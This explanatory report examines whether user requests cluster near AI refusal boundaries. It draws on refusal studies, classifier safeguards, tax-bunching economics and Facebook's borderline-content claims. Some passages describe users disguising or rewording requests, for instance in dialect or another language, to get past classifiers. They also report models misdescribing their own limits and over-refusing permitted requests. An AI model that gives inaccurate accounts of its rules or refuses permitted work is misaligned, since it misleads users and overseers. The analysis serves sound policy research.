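# Does user demand gather near the limits of what AI models will do, and how does it press on content policies?

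## What a refusal boundary is, and what it means for demand to lie near it

Companies that run generative AI models limit what the models will produce. A refusal occurs when a system declines all or part of a request, either through the model's own reply or through a separate filter. As requests on a topic become more severe or explicit, a system gradually shifts from usually complying to usually refusing, and the region where this happens is its refusal boundary. A near-boundary request is one that the system grants but would refuse if it were slightly more severe or explicit.

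The number of requests near the refusal boundary matters to a provider because, if there are many, a small shift in the boundary changes the answer for a lot of people. Users whose requests fall just outside it can also point to very similar requests that the system grants. The idea that demand gathers there comes from social media, where Facebook (2018) described engagement rising as posts approach the edge of what its rules allow, "regardless of where we set our policy lines". Facebook published this description on the same day as Mark Zuckerberg's note *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018).

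### The layers behind a refusal

A refusal can come from the provider's written policy, the behaviour the model learned in training, or the filters around the model.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public written policy for its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule prohibits the model from helping someone make a bomb, but a user who asks to be insulted for fun overrides a default against abuse, and the model should generally play along. A user's instructions can therefore change part of the written limit. Separate usage policies cover what people may do with the products.

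Developers train a model to refuse in line with a written policy. The training can allow for more than a plain yes or no. OpenAI's "safe completion" method, for instance, rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the policy. Trained models don't always follow the policy, and OpenAI gives four reasons why its production models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a revised text, it can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text, it cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

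Filters, or classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check what goes into and comes out of the main model. Anthropic runs them on every request to its Claude Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They also check whatever else the model reads, such as files and search results, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a block. The block may come before the answer starts or partway through it. In biology and a few other fields, the user can then get an answer from a less capable Claude model, which has its own safeguards.

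These classifiers have their own written rules, which Anthropic deliberately makes broad enough to cover some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless, so a request can lie at the boundary without being close to dangerous. When Fable 5 came out, the classifier blocked almost all biology. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. This moved the boundary a long way for a user with a question about a lab result, though the announcement mentions no change to Fable 5 itself.

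The contribution of each layer varies widely between models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026 and used the providers' technical signals to tell filter blocks from refusals that the model wrote. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the input classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model wrote 790 refusals, so a study of its written replies alone would miss about half of its refusals. Of the 794 stopped prompts, 517 came from sets that their makers had labelled benign. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 policy blocks and 1,029 written refusals. The input filters stopped no prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

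### How steep the boundary is

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) 300 base requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The requests ranged from level 1 (clearly safe) to level 5 (clearly harmful). The refusal rate was 0.3% at level 3, which Gondil had labelled "borderline", and 57% at level 4, "likely harmful". Because this sharp rise came above the level labelled borderline, intuition may be a poor guide to where the boundary lies.

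Gondil reports those two rates only for the models combined. For each model, Gondil counts the requests with mixed outcomes, where the model refused one wording and answered another. There were 75 for GPT-5.2, between 32 and 38 for each of the two Claude models, and 18 for Llama. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and Gondil takes this to mean that models nearly always comply or nearly always refuse, and switch sharply between the two. This inference is weak because three wordings allow only four possible rates (0, 33, 67 and 100%), so that range would be almost empty however the models behaved.

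Gondil also asked each model, in a separate conversation, to predict whether it would refuse. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama to 95.7% for Sonnet 4.5, but fell to between 56% and 79% on the requests with mixed outcomes. The study measures this drop with d′ = z(H) − z(F), from signal detection theory, where H is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, F is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the predictions are no better than chance. GPT-5.2 scored 2.40 overall but only 0.51 on requests that it usually, but not always, answered. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted 60 refusals and failed to predict only 3, so a user who asked it about its limits would think them stricter than they are.

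Jordan's data allow a comparison by model, but on a coarser scale. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused. The benign and controversial prompts come from PHTest, which measures over-refusal (refusing requests that the policy allows). The harmful prompts come from StrongREJECT, so the difference in refusal rates between controversial and harmful prompts reflects a change of source as well as of severity.

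| Model | Benign | Controversial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, written refusals | 1.5 | 3.0 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, classifier blocks | 3.3 | 12.4 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.7 | 20.1 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 1.6 | 4.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.3 | 10.2 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 | 8.4 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7 | 5.8 | 94.9 |

Every model's refusal rate rises, but at different speeds. Opus 5 appears far more permissive than Haiku 4.5 on the controversial prompts if the classifier's blocks are left out. Including them brings Opus 5's rate to 15.4%. These prompts come from test sets that probe refusals, so the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic.

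A model can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt another time. Jordan sent each refused prompt outside the harmful sets to the same model four more times. For most models, roughly a tenth of these prompts drew at least one refusal and at least one answer. That share depends heavily on how one counts the replies on which Jordan's two AI judges disagreed.

The boundary also varies by topic and model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, non-compliance was 95% for requests about violent crimes and 47% for specialised advice. Overall compliance ranged from 8% for the strictest model to 38% for the most permissive.

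### Written rules, self-described rules and behaviour

A provider's policy does not reliably show where the boundary lies, because models do not always follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), the first systematic audit of whether models follow their own providers' published specifications, covered 16 models from six developers and found significant gaps. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite that OpenAI has since published for the same purpose, and reports broad improvement from model to model.

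Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against hard constraints, the rules a specification states with words like "must". Claude Haiku broke Anthropic's in 0 of 88 test prompts and Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87, while GPT-4o broke OpenAI's in 58 of 160. The GPT-4o version was sixteen months older than the specification it was tested against, but the newer GPT-5.5 still broke 31.7% of the hard constraints on a matched set, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. This is only indirect evidence about refusals, because the study left out the rules that matter most here. Testing those 88 rules, 87 of them from the providers' specifications, would have meant asking for prohibited content.

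*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closer. Mittal asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, for each of 45 categories of harm, whether they refuse by default, when they make exceptions, and whether the framing of a request matters. A judge model sorted the answers into absolute rules (always refuse), conditional rules (refuse unless a stated condition holds) and adaptive rules (framing also matters). Mittal then ran the same models on benchmark prompts, 47,496 observations in all, and computed how often their behaviour matched the stated rule.

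The match between stated rules and behaviour was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek and 0.25 for Llama, where 1 is perfect. However, o4-mini's score excludes 13 of the 45 categories because it gave no usable rule for them. All four models had the same type of rule in only 5 categories, or 11%. In most mismatches between rule and behaviour, a model claimed to refuse without exception and then complied. DeepSeek claimed an absolute rule against religious proselytising and then complied with all ten test prompts on it, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism.

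That example also shows why the scores should be read with care. Few people would expect a chatbot to refuse such a post, and the "rule" may come more from the questionnaire than from anything the model learned, since the questionnaire presented the topic as a matter of safety policy and required precise answers. Mittal concedes that the format may push models towards absolute statements. Blocks by Microsoft's Azure filter also counted as refusals by the model, so the scores partly reflect the filter. Mittal found that rewording the harmful prompts, for instance in dialect or another language, cut GPT-4.1's refusals from 67% to 23%, but the first stage of scoring searched for phrases like "I cannot", so a refusal in Chinese could have been counted as compliance. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but the gap is large enough that nobody should rely on a model's or provider's description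 of the model's limits to learn where refusals begin, which has to be measured by sending requests and counting refusals.

### Severity scales

Counting refusals shows which requests fail, but saying that another request lies *near* them requires a measure of distance.

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides a severity scale that could be used to measure how near a request lies to a refusal boundary. The scale runs from level 0 (safe) to level 4 (extreme risk), with separate descriptions for 11 topics. The level depends on seven dimensions, including whether a text discusses, instructs or endorses, whether it targets one person or a group, and how graphic it is. For privacy invasion, an explanation of the dangers of data leaks is level 1, general or fictional accounts of how to hack someone are level 2, detailed instructions for spying on a person are level 3, and a detailed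 strategy for breaking into a government computer is level 4.

The scale rates answers, and the same request can get answers at any level. Asked how to build a bomb, a system might decline, describe the history of bombings, sketch the general process or give a working guide. To place a request on the scale, one would have to rate the answer a fully compliant system would give. Neighbouring levels are also hard to tell apart. When human annotators rated the same texts, their agreement was 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

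Yin and colleagues also ran existing filters on texts from each level, and the filters generally flagged more texts at higher levels. Meta's LlamaGuard3 flagged 10.2% of level 1 texts, 46.4% of level 2, 77.3% of level 3 and 75.3% of level 4. If severity were defined by how often the current system refuses, rather than by the rubric, every policy change would regrade the requests, and nobody could tell whether users were asking for different things or only the measure had changed.

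### Three claims about demand

"Demand gathers near the limit" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

One possible meaning is that people engage more with an individual item near the limit than with a milder one. Facebook made this claim. Testing it requires engagement figures for individual items at several levels of severity, with topic and audience held equal. The claim does not apply directly to chatbots, because a private answer has no audience to like or share it. The nearest equivalent is whether the user sends another message.

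The claim that demand lies near the boundary could also mean that a large share of all requests falls close to it. To check this, researchers could take a random sample of all user requests, rate each one for severity, and compare the ratings with the point where the system starts to refuse.

The last claim is that the limit itself causes requests to pile up just inside it, because people tone down or reword what they would otherwise have asked. This is called bunching. Researchers could show it by finding more requests just inside the limit than the surrounding distribution predicts, and finding that this excess moves when the provider moves the limit.

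Suppose a hypothetical service gets 10,000 requests a day, and 50 of them lie one level below the point of refusal. If those 50 lead, on average, to twice as many follow-up messages as other requests, the claim about engagement holds, even though near-limit requests are only half a percent of the total. Now suppose that 3,000 requests lie there because the service attracts people who write dark fiction. The claim about volume then holds. But if the provider loosens the limit by one level and those users keep asking for the same things, the limit did not cause their requests to gather near it.

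## Theory: why requests might gather at a limit, and what each explanation predicts

The simplest view is that a limit has no effect on what people ask for. On this view, most users want something mild, fewer want something harsher, and demand keeps falling as severity rises, with no change in the pattern at the limit. This is the null hypothesis. Three fields give reasons to doubt it. Public economists study how people cluster at tax thresholds, computer scientists study how people alter what they submit to a classifier, and psychologists study how a ban can make people want the banned thing more.

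### A worked example

Suppose a service sorts a day's requests into eight bands of severity. With no limit, the bands would hold 640, 320, 160, 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 requests, or 1,275 in all. Now suppose the service refuses everything beyond band 4. Under the null view, it serves 1,200 requests and refuses 75, and band 4 holds 80 requests, just under 7% of those served.

Now suppose users tone down 40% of the 75 refused requests, just enough to get an answer. Those 30 requests then fall in band 4. The table counts each request once, in its final form, and the last column shows what happens if the provider then moves the limit out by one band.

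| Band | No limit | Limit after band 4 | Limit after band 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 3 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 4 | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| 5 | 40 | 24 (refused) | 54 |
| 6 | 20 | 12 (refused) | 12 (refused) |
| 7 | 10 | 6 (refused) | 6 (refused) |
| 8 | 5 | 3 (refused) | 3 (refused) |

The limit has made band 4 more than a third larger than it would otherwise be, but this heap is easy to miss. At 110 requests, band 4 is still smaller than band 3, so a chart of the raw counts slopes downwards all the way to the limit. Band 4 is also only 9% of the 1,230 requests served, so someone checking whether much of the demand lies near the limit would conclude that it doesn't.

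Moving the limit is the decisive test. Once the provider serves band 5, users who had toned down band 5 requests to band 4 send them unchanged, and some users who want more than band 5 tone their requests down to band 5 instead of band 4. Band 4 falls back to 80, and band 5 rises from 24 to 54, 14 more than it would hold with no limit. On the null view, band 4 would hold 80 and band 5 would hold 40 both before and after the move.

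Most activity on a service could still be mild even if Facebook's claim about higher engagement per item held in full. For example, if each request in band 4 leads to three further messages and each request in band 1 leads to one, band 4 produces 330 messages and band 1 produces 640.

### Bunching at tax thresholds

Economists distinguish two kinds of tax threshold. At a kink, the tax rate on each further dollar goes up. At a notch, the total tax bill jumps, so a person who earns slightly more than the threshold takes home less than someone who earns exactly that amount. A refusal is closer to a notch, because a request slightly over the limit gets the user nothing.

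In the basic model, incomes would follow a smooth distribution if the threshold did not exist. Call its density h₀, the number of people per dollar of income, and call the threshold k. People who would have earned a little more than k cut back to exactly k. If the last person to do so comes down by an amount Δz, the excess mass B at the threshold is everyone who would have been in that stretch:

B = ∫ h₀(z) dz from k to k + Δz ≈ h₀(k) × Δz

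If there are two taxpayers per dollar of income, and people earning up to $500 above the threshold k lower their income to k, about 1,000 extra people will have incomes at k. Economists work backwards from the number of extra people, dividing it by the number of taxpayers per dollar to find how far people were willing to lower their income.

It is hard to estimate how many people would have been just below the threshold anyway. *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects* (Alosa, 2025), a set of lecture slides, describes the standard method. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold and extends it across the gap. The excess is the sum of the differences between the observed count c and the curve's count ĉ in each income bin j just below the threshold, or B = Σ(cⱼ − ĉⱼ). At a notch, the number of extra people below the threshold should equal the number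 missing above it. In the worked example, the excess is 110 − 80 = 30, and bands 5 to 8 are short by 16, 8, 4 and 2, which also add up to 30. When some people respond to a tax by dropping out altogether, more people are missing above the threshold than are added below it. Chatbot users who take refused requests to another service would create the same imbalance.

Fitting a curve can give badly wrong estimates. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024) simulated taxpayers who could not hit their target income exactly. Part of the heap fell outside the range excluded from the curve fit, which pulled the curve up and made the heap look smaller. In some of their set-ups, the standard method underestimated the response by as much as half. Alosa describes comparing the distribution instead with that of a group the threshold does not affect, or with that of the same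 population before the threshold changed. A provider could make the second comparison using logs from before a policy change.

A limit can matter to people without producing a heap, and real tax data contain fewer heaps than the basic model predicts. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching in US tax returns from 1979 to 1994 only at the first kink, where people start to owe tax. Even there the bunching formed a hump rather than a spike, because people control their incomes only roughly. Saez found none at the higher kink, where the rate jumps from 15% to 28%, even several years after Congress introduced it.

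A tax reform in 1986 moved the first kink, which gives a rough version of the decisive test. The heap at the new kink was much larger in 1994 than in 1988, so it did follow the limit, but it took years. For single filers, the new kink fell where incomes were most common anyway, so one year's data could not distinguish bunching from the natural peak. Saez was persuaded that they were bunching because the peak moved from above the kink in 1988 onto it by 1994.

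The journal version of *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could explain this. Self-employed people can change the income they report without changing the income they earn, so the bunching need not mean that anyone worked less. Typing a different request is easier still, which suggests that chatbot users might bunch more than taxpayers do, and that some would change only how the request looks.

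### Changing a request to pass a classifier

Computer scientists model this kind of adjustment as strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), one player publishes a classifier, and a second player, who knows how it works, may alter an input before submitting it. The paper gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

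Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y), where x is the original input, y is the version submitted, c is the cost of changing x into y, and f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises f by 2. If x would pass, Contestant submits it unchanged. If x would fail, Contestant submits the passing version with the lowest cost, provided that cost is less than 2, and otherwise leaves x unchanged and is rejected.

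If chatbot users behave this way, toned-down requests should lie at the edge of what the system grants, and most should come from just outside it. The worked example assumed for simplicity that 40% of users in every refused band tone down their requests. Suppose instead that 30 of the 40 users in band 5 do so and nobody beyond band 5 does. Band 5 then shrinks to 10 instead of 24, and bands 6 to 8 keep all their requests. Band 4 still grows to 110, so a researcher would also have to look at the refused requests to learn which users are adjusting.

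Some users cannot tone down a request without defeating its purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and noted that a spammer who removes the link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, a history of weapons is little help to someone who wants working instructions for one. That person can only disguise the request. Disguised requests would gather at the limit in the classifier's own scores, but not on a severity scale that rates the answer the user wants.

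Users who would otherwise ask for something milder can also move up to the limit. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models people on social media who gain attention by following a harmful trend. A person who would naturally post x gains from moving in the trend's direction e, but loses c times the square of the distance moved. With no filter, the best post is x + e/(2c). If the filter would flag that post but not the original, the person instead chooses the point on the filter's boundary nearest to it. The posts at the boundary then include some from people who had nothing severe to say but went as far as the rules allowed to gain attention. A private chat has no audience, so this effect should be weaker there, except among users who plan to publish what the model makes.

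*Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption. Its model of moderation treats toxicity as a fixed trait, as some psychological research on online trolls suggests, so a toxic user either posts something toxic or posts nothing. Because users never tone down their posts, the posts can't gather at the limit. Both assumptions probably fit some chatbot users. A novelist can soften a scene and keep the story, but someone who wants one particular image will find it much harder to compromise.

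All of this bunching depends on people knowing roughly where the limit is. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines a case where they did not know. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement scored each comment, and the system hid comments above one score and deleted those above a higher one. Users never saw the scores. The study covered 412 million comments and found no sign that they piled up just below either threshold. Its test looks for a sudden jump in the number of comments at the threshold, so it could miss a cluster spread across both sides, but the result is what the theory predicts for a limit that people cannot see.

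Hardt and colleagues warn, however, that secrecy is not a robust defence, because outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. This is far easier with a chatbot than with a school or a tax office, because a refusal usually arrives within seconds and trying again takes almost no effort. A user can therefore find the boundary by trial and error, without having read any policy. Data on retries would be needed to show how many users do this.

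### Reactance

Psychological reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* traces the idea to Brehm in 1966. People can restore the freedom by getting the forbidden thing or by valuing it more highly. *Beyond Healthiness*, an article on food labels, describes research in which people choosing between products liked one of them more after learning that it was unexpectedly unavailable. According to *Taming the white bear*, a study of thought suppression, the theory predicts that people react more strongly to being told not to do something than to being told to do it.

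Reactance, which is easily confused with bunching, raises demand for the refused thing itself. If the limit in the worked example raised demand for what lies beyond it by 20%, requests in bands 5 to 8 would rise from 75 to 90 and the day's total from 1,275 to 1,290, while band 4 stayed at 80. Bunching would instead reduce requests in the refused bands without changing the total.

Reactance could produce a heap inside the limit in one way. *Analysis and Psychoeducational Implications of the Behavior Factor During the COVID-19 Emergency* describes "related boomerang effects", in which people turn to something similar to what they have lost, such as smoking more when drugs are banned. A user who is refused an explicit scene might ask for several suggestive ones. Band 4 would grow, but the extra requests would add to the refused ones, not replace them.

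Reactance concerns freedoms that people believe they have, so the theory also predicts that users will react most strongly when a provider withdraws something it used to allow, and much less to a limit that was there when they signed up.

The Facebook data count against the simplest version of this explanation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared users whose comments scored just above the deletion threshold with users just below it. Among people with no recent violations, a deletion roughly halved the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week, a drop of about 0.12 from the comparison group's average of 0.23. After four weeks, those users were commenting about as much as before but still breaking the rules less. If deletion had mainly made people want to break the rules, violations should have increased. Facebook also sent these users a warning, though, and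 suspended repeat offenders for a day. A chatbot's refusal often carries no penalty, so users who feel reactance have less to deter them.

### What a heap does to the cost of errors

Which explanation is right matters in practice to a provider because classifiers make most of their mistakes near the limit, where permitted and forbidden requests look alike. If n(s) is the number of requests at severity s and e(s) is the share the classifier gets wrong, the number of wrong decisions is Σ n(s) × e(s). Far from the limit e(s) is close to zero, so the total is roughly the number of requests near the limit times the error rate there.

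Suppose the classifier gets 10% of requests wrong in bands 4 and 5 and none elsewhere. With no heap, it wrongly refuses 8 requests in band 4 and wrongly grants 4 in band 5, or 12 errors in all. With the heap, band 4 holds 110 requests and band 5 holds 24, so the expected number of errors rises to 11 + 2.4 = 13.4. The increase is small because band 5 lost requests as band 4 gained them. It is larger if the toned-down requests are right next to the line, as strategic classification predicts. If the classifier does no better than chance there, the 30 requests added to band 4 produce 15 errors instead of 3.

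The result is worse if the 30 newcomers have disguised their requests, changing only the wording while still seeking answers that the policy forbids. The classifier labels their requests as ordinary band 4 requests and lets 27 of them through. A provider that sees only the size of the heap cannot tell whether the people in it settled for less or got past the filter.

A provider can respond by adding a safety margin like the one in Anthropic's biology classifier. If it moves the working limit to the end of band 3, the classifier again gets 10% wrong on either side of the new line, and users don't adjust, the classifier refuses 16 requests in band 3 and 72 in band 4. Over-refusals rise from 8 to 88, while the 4 wrongly granted requests in band 5 disappear, so the margin adds 20 over-refusals for each wrongly granted request it prevents.

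Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm at stake. Let H be the harm from granting a forbidden request and V the harm from refusing a permitted one. The provider should refuse a request with probability p of being forbidden when p × H > (1 − p) × V, or equivalently when p > V/(V + H). If H is 20 times V, the provider should refuse any request with more than about a 5% chance of being forbidden. For help with a biological weapon, H/V could be in the millions, which can justify a very wide margin. For a rude joke, H/V may be below one, and then a margin makes no sense.

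The margin doesn't get rid of the heap either. With the limit after band 3, the provider refuses 155 requests at first. If users again tone down 40% of them, 62 more land in band 3, which grows from 160 to 222. The provider benefits because the policy permits the requests on both sides of the working line, so a mistake there does little harm. But 32 of the 62 toned-down requests came from band 4, so users had to change requests that the policy allowed. Ahmadi and colleagues cite 2019 research by Milli and others, which found that defences against gaming increase the burden on the people being classified.

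Ahmadi and colleagues recommend setting the threshold so that much of the content lies near it, which seems to contradict the argument above. They reason that the filter restrains only people who would otherwise have followed the harmful trend further, so a threshold with few people near it would restrain almost nobody. But their model leaves out classification errors, which would be more common with so much content near the threshold.

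### Where the comparison with taxes fails

People misread tax thresholds even though they are published as exact amounts. Gelber and Jones studied the Earnings Test, which applies to people who work while drawing US Social Security benefits, and found evidence that people treat a kink as a notch. Anagol and colleagues saw a similar pattern at the lowest income tax threshold in South Africa. Chatbot users have much less information about where the limits are, since even the model's own account of them is unreliable. If users believed Claude Sonnet 4's overcautious predictions, they would stop well short of the real limit, and a researcher who looked for a cluster of requests at that limit would find none.

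The limit is also inconsistent. A tax office applies the same rate to the same income every time, but a chatbot sometimes answers a prompt it has just refused. Suppose a user values a band 4 answer at 10 and a band 5 answer at 15, and the system grants 90% of band 4 requests and 50% of band 5 requests. With only one attempt, band 4 is the better choice, worth 9 on average against 7.5. If retrying takes no effort, the user does better to ask for band 5 several times and fall back on band 4 only if that fails. This spreads the heap out and fills the gap above the limit with failed attempts, so band 5 would contain 40 or more prompts in a raw count instead of 24. Researchers would need to link each user's attempts to see that anyone had moved.

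Severity also has no natural unit, unlike income. Human raters using the BingoGuard scale agreed only moderately on a text's level. If raters place a fifth of requests one band too high or too low, about 6 of the 30 extra requests in band 4 are counted in the wrong band, which shrinks a heap that was already hard to see.

Finally, refusal boundaries move faster than tax thresholds. American taxpayers were still adjusting to the 1986 reform in 1994, while Anthropic removed most of its biology blocks in a single update. Some users will keep toning down their requests to stay within a limit that no longer exists, so requests will remain clustered at the old boundary for a while. A researcher can wait for these users to adjust, but by then the provider may well have released a new model and attracted different users, either of which could have changed the pattern of requests.

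## Social media data: engagement with posts close to the rules

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made the company's claim about engagement near its rules in a few paragraphs of his note of 15 November 2018. The full text is in Facebook's *info FB nav misinfo working group call* (2020), an email to a Dutch disinformation group that the country's health ministry later published.

### Zuckerberg's claim and remedy

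Zuckerberg wrote that average engagement rises towards the line "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", even when people tell Facebook afterwards that they dislike the content. He said the pattern held for almost every category. Before Facebook began to penalise them, photos close to the nudity line, with revealing clothing or suggestive poses, got more engagement on average. So did offensive posts that fell short of its definition of hate speech. Bloomberg News' *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018) quotes him speaking slightly more cautiously on a call with reporters that day, when he said that people "seem to engage with it more" as content nears the line.

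Zuckerberg's note does not give the size of the rise or the number of posts, or explain how Facebook measured a post's distance from a rule. Its two charts, one for the surge of engagement near the line and one for the remedy, illustrate the claim but provide no evidence for it. They "look mathematical but are not", as Gillespie (2022) remarks in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*.

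Zuckerberg proposed showing posts to fewer people the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. The company would train AI systems to detect this borderline content. He expected the change to affect what people post as well as what they see, because they would no longer gain by going as far as the rules allow. Some people had suggested moving the line between allowed and banned content instead. He replied that this is sometimes worth considering, but that the same pattern would reappear at the new line and leave people with the same incentive.

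### Does the line itself attract engagement?

Engagement could rise toward the line, wherever Facebook draws it, simply because people engage more with more sensational posts, regardless of the rules. For example, suppose posts at severity levels 1 to 6 get 10, 12, 15, 20, 28 and 40 reactions on average. If Facebook permits everything up to level 4, engagement rises all the way to the line and peaks at 20. If it permits level 5 too, the same happens, with a peak of 28. Zuckerberg's claim is true in both cases, although the line has no effect on how people react to any post.

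Alternatively, the line itself might affect engagement. Some people might enjoy a post because it is almost forbidden, or authors who want attention might put their best work into posts that go as far as the rules allow. In that case, posts at level 4 should get fewer reactions once Facebook permits level 5. Testing this would require engagement figures for the same kind of post before and after a rule change, and Zuckerberg gave none. His comparison with cable news and tabloids better fits the simpler explanation that sensational posts get more reactions wherever the line is. If that explanation is right, tightening the rule from level 5 to level 4 would still leave authors with a reason to be sensational, but it would reduce their maximum gain from 28 reactions to 20.

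Facebook's ranking system also affects how much engagement a post gets. Rogers (2025) explains in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* that counts of likes and shares cannot separate what users want from what a platform recommends to them. Suppose Facebook shows a mild post and a borderline post to 1,000 people each, and 20 people react to the mild one and 30 to the borderline one. If the feed then shows each post to another 100 people per reaction, and people react at the same rates as before, the mild post will have 60 reactions and the borderline post 120. The borderline post gets twice the engagement, although people were only one and a half times as likely to react to it.

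### The memo of April 2019

Borderline content on Facebook got ten times as many views as content the company had flagged as clearly breaking its rules, according to an internal memo dated 15 April 2019. This figure comes from Newslaundry's *Of borderline content ignored by Facebook, 40% was problematic*, a summary of a report in the *Indian Express*.

This ratio does not prove Zuckerberg's claim that borderline posts do better than milder ones, because the memo compares borderline posts with worse ones, which Facebook deletes. If every post gets 100 views an hour for ten hours, and Facebook deletes the violating ones after the first hour, borderline posts get ten times the views even though nobody prefers them. Early deletion was common by then, at least for some kinds of content. Zuckerberg's note reports that, of the content Facebook removed, its systems had flagged 96% of the nudity and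 99% of the terrorist content before any user reported it.

Newslaundry also does not specify whether the ratio refers to views per post or total views. If it refers to total views, ten times as many borderline posts could explain the whole difference. And a view is not the same as engagement, since people see many posts they never react to.

Some of the "borderline" posts may have been violations that moderators missed. The memo classed nearly 40% of the borderline content that moderators had left alone as problematic, including hate, nudity and violence. Zuckerberg had also admitted that reviewers made the wrong decision in more than 10% of cases for some types of content. The memo also said that borderline content "gets more interaction than benign posts", which is closer to his claim, but the summary gives no figure for this.

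### YouTube's policy and the word "borderline"

YouTube announced a similar policy in January 2019, saying it would recommend fewer videos that came close to violating its guidelines or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as 9/11. The videos stayed on the site for anyone who looked for them. By December 2019 YouTube was claiming that the policy worked, according to coverage cited in *Borderline speech* (Heldt, 2020).

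However, a fall in viewing would be weak evidence about demand, because YouTube can reduce a video's views by no longer recommending it, even if people want to watch it just as much. To learn about demand, YouTube would have to check whether people who no longer get these recommendations search for similar videos.

It is also unclear which rule YouTube's examples are close to. A flat-earth video, for instance, is not a milder version of something that YouTube bans. This is why Gillespie objects to the term "borderline", which treats complicated social behaviour as if it lay on a single scale from acceptable to unacceptable, with a rule clearly dividing the two. He prefers to call the practice "reduction".

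Macdonald and Vaughan (2023), in *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values*, object to the same vagueness on legal grounds. International human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be clear enough for people to predict what they cover, and Macdonald and Vaughan argue that platforms should meet that standard too. They find that existing definitions of borderline content are too imprecise to give users fair warning. The term covers sexual images, gore, vaccine misinformation and much else, with no clear theme connecting them. A fixed list of categories would be clearer but would soon go out of date, while an open-ended list would leave platforms to decide what belongs on it. Macdonald and Vaughan suggest a fixed list that platforms could add to only after consultation and independent oversight.

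Heldt describes borderline speech as in "legal limbo" because it breaks neither the law nor the platform's rules, but platforms still penalize it. She wants platforms to explain their decision whenever they remove or downgrade such speech. Her opening example is a photo of onions that Facebook's algorithm removed in 2020 because they were arranged in an "overtly sexual manner".

The vague definition also weakens the evidence for Zuckerberg's claim. Meta, Facebook's parent company, used to describe borderline content as "sensationalist or provocative", according to Macdonald and Vaughan. If reviewers label posts as borderline partly because they are sensational, and sensational posts get more engagement regardless of how close they are to the rules, borderline posts will get more engagement almost by definition. A proper test would need reviewers to rate how close a post is to a specific rule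 without considering how sensational it is.

### Borderline outlets around three US elections

Outside researchers can rarely check such claims, because Facebook controls the data. In their chapter of the 2025 volume, Richard Rogers and Kamila Koronska used BuzzSumo, a commercial tool that ranks web links by Facebook engagement (reactions, shares and comments combined). They followed a method that the journalist Craig Silverman used for BuzzFeed News in 2016, searching for candidates' names and campaign issues, collecting the links with the most engagement, and sorting them by type of outlet.

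Silverman found that "fake news" got more engagement than mainstream news in the last months before the 2016 election. He counted both impostor news sites and openly ideological "hyperpartisan" ones as fake news. Rogers repeated the analysis in 2020 and found the problem slightly worse by Silverman's definition, but barely visible by Facebook's narrower definition of "false news", which left out hyperpartisan sites.

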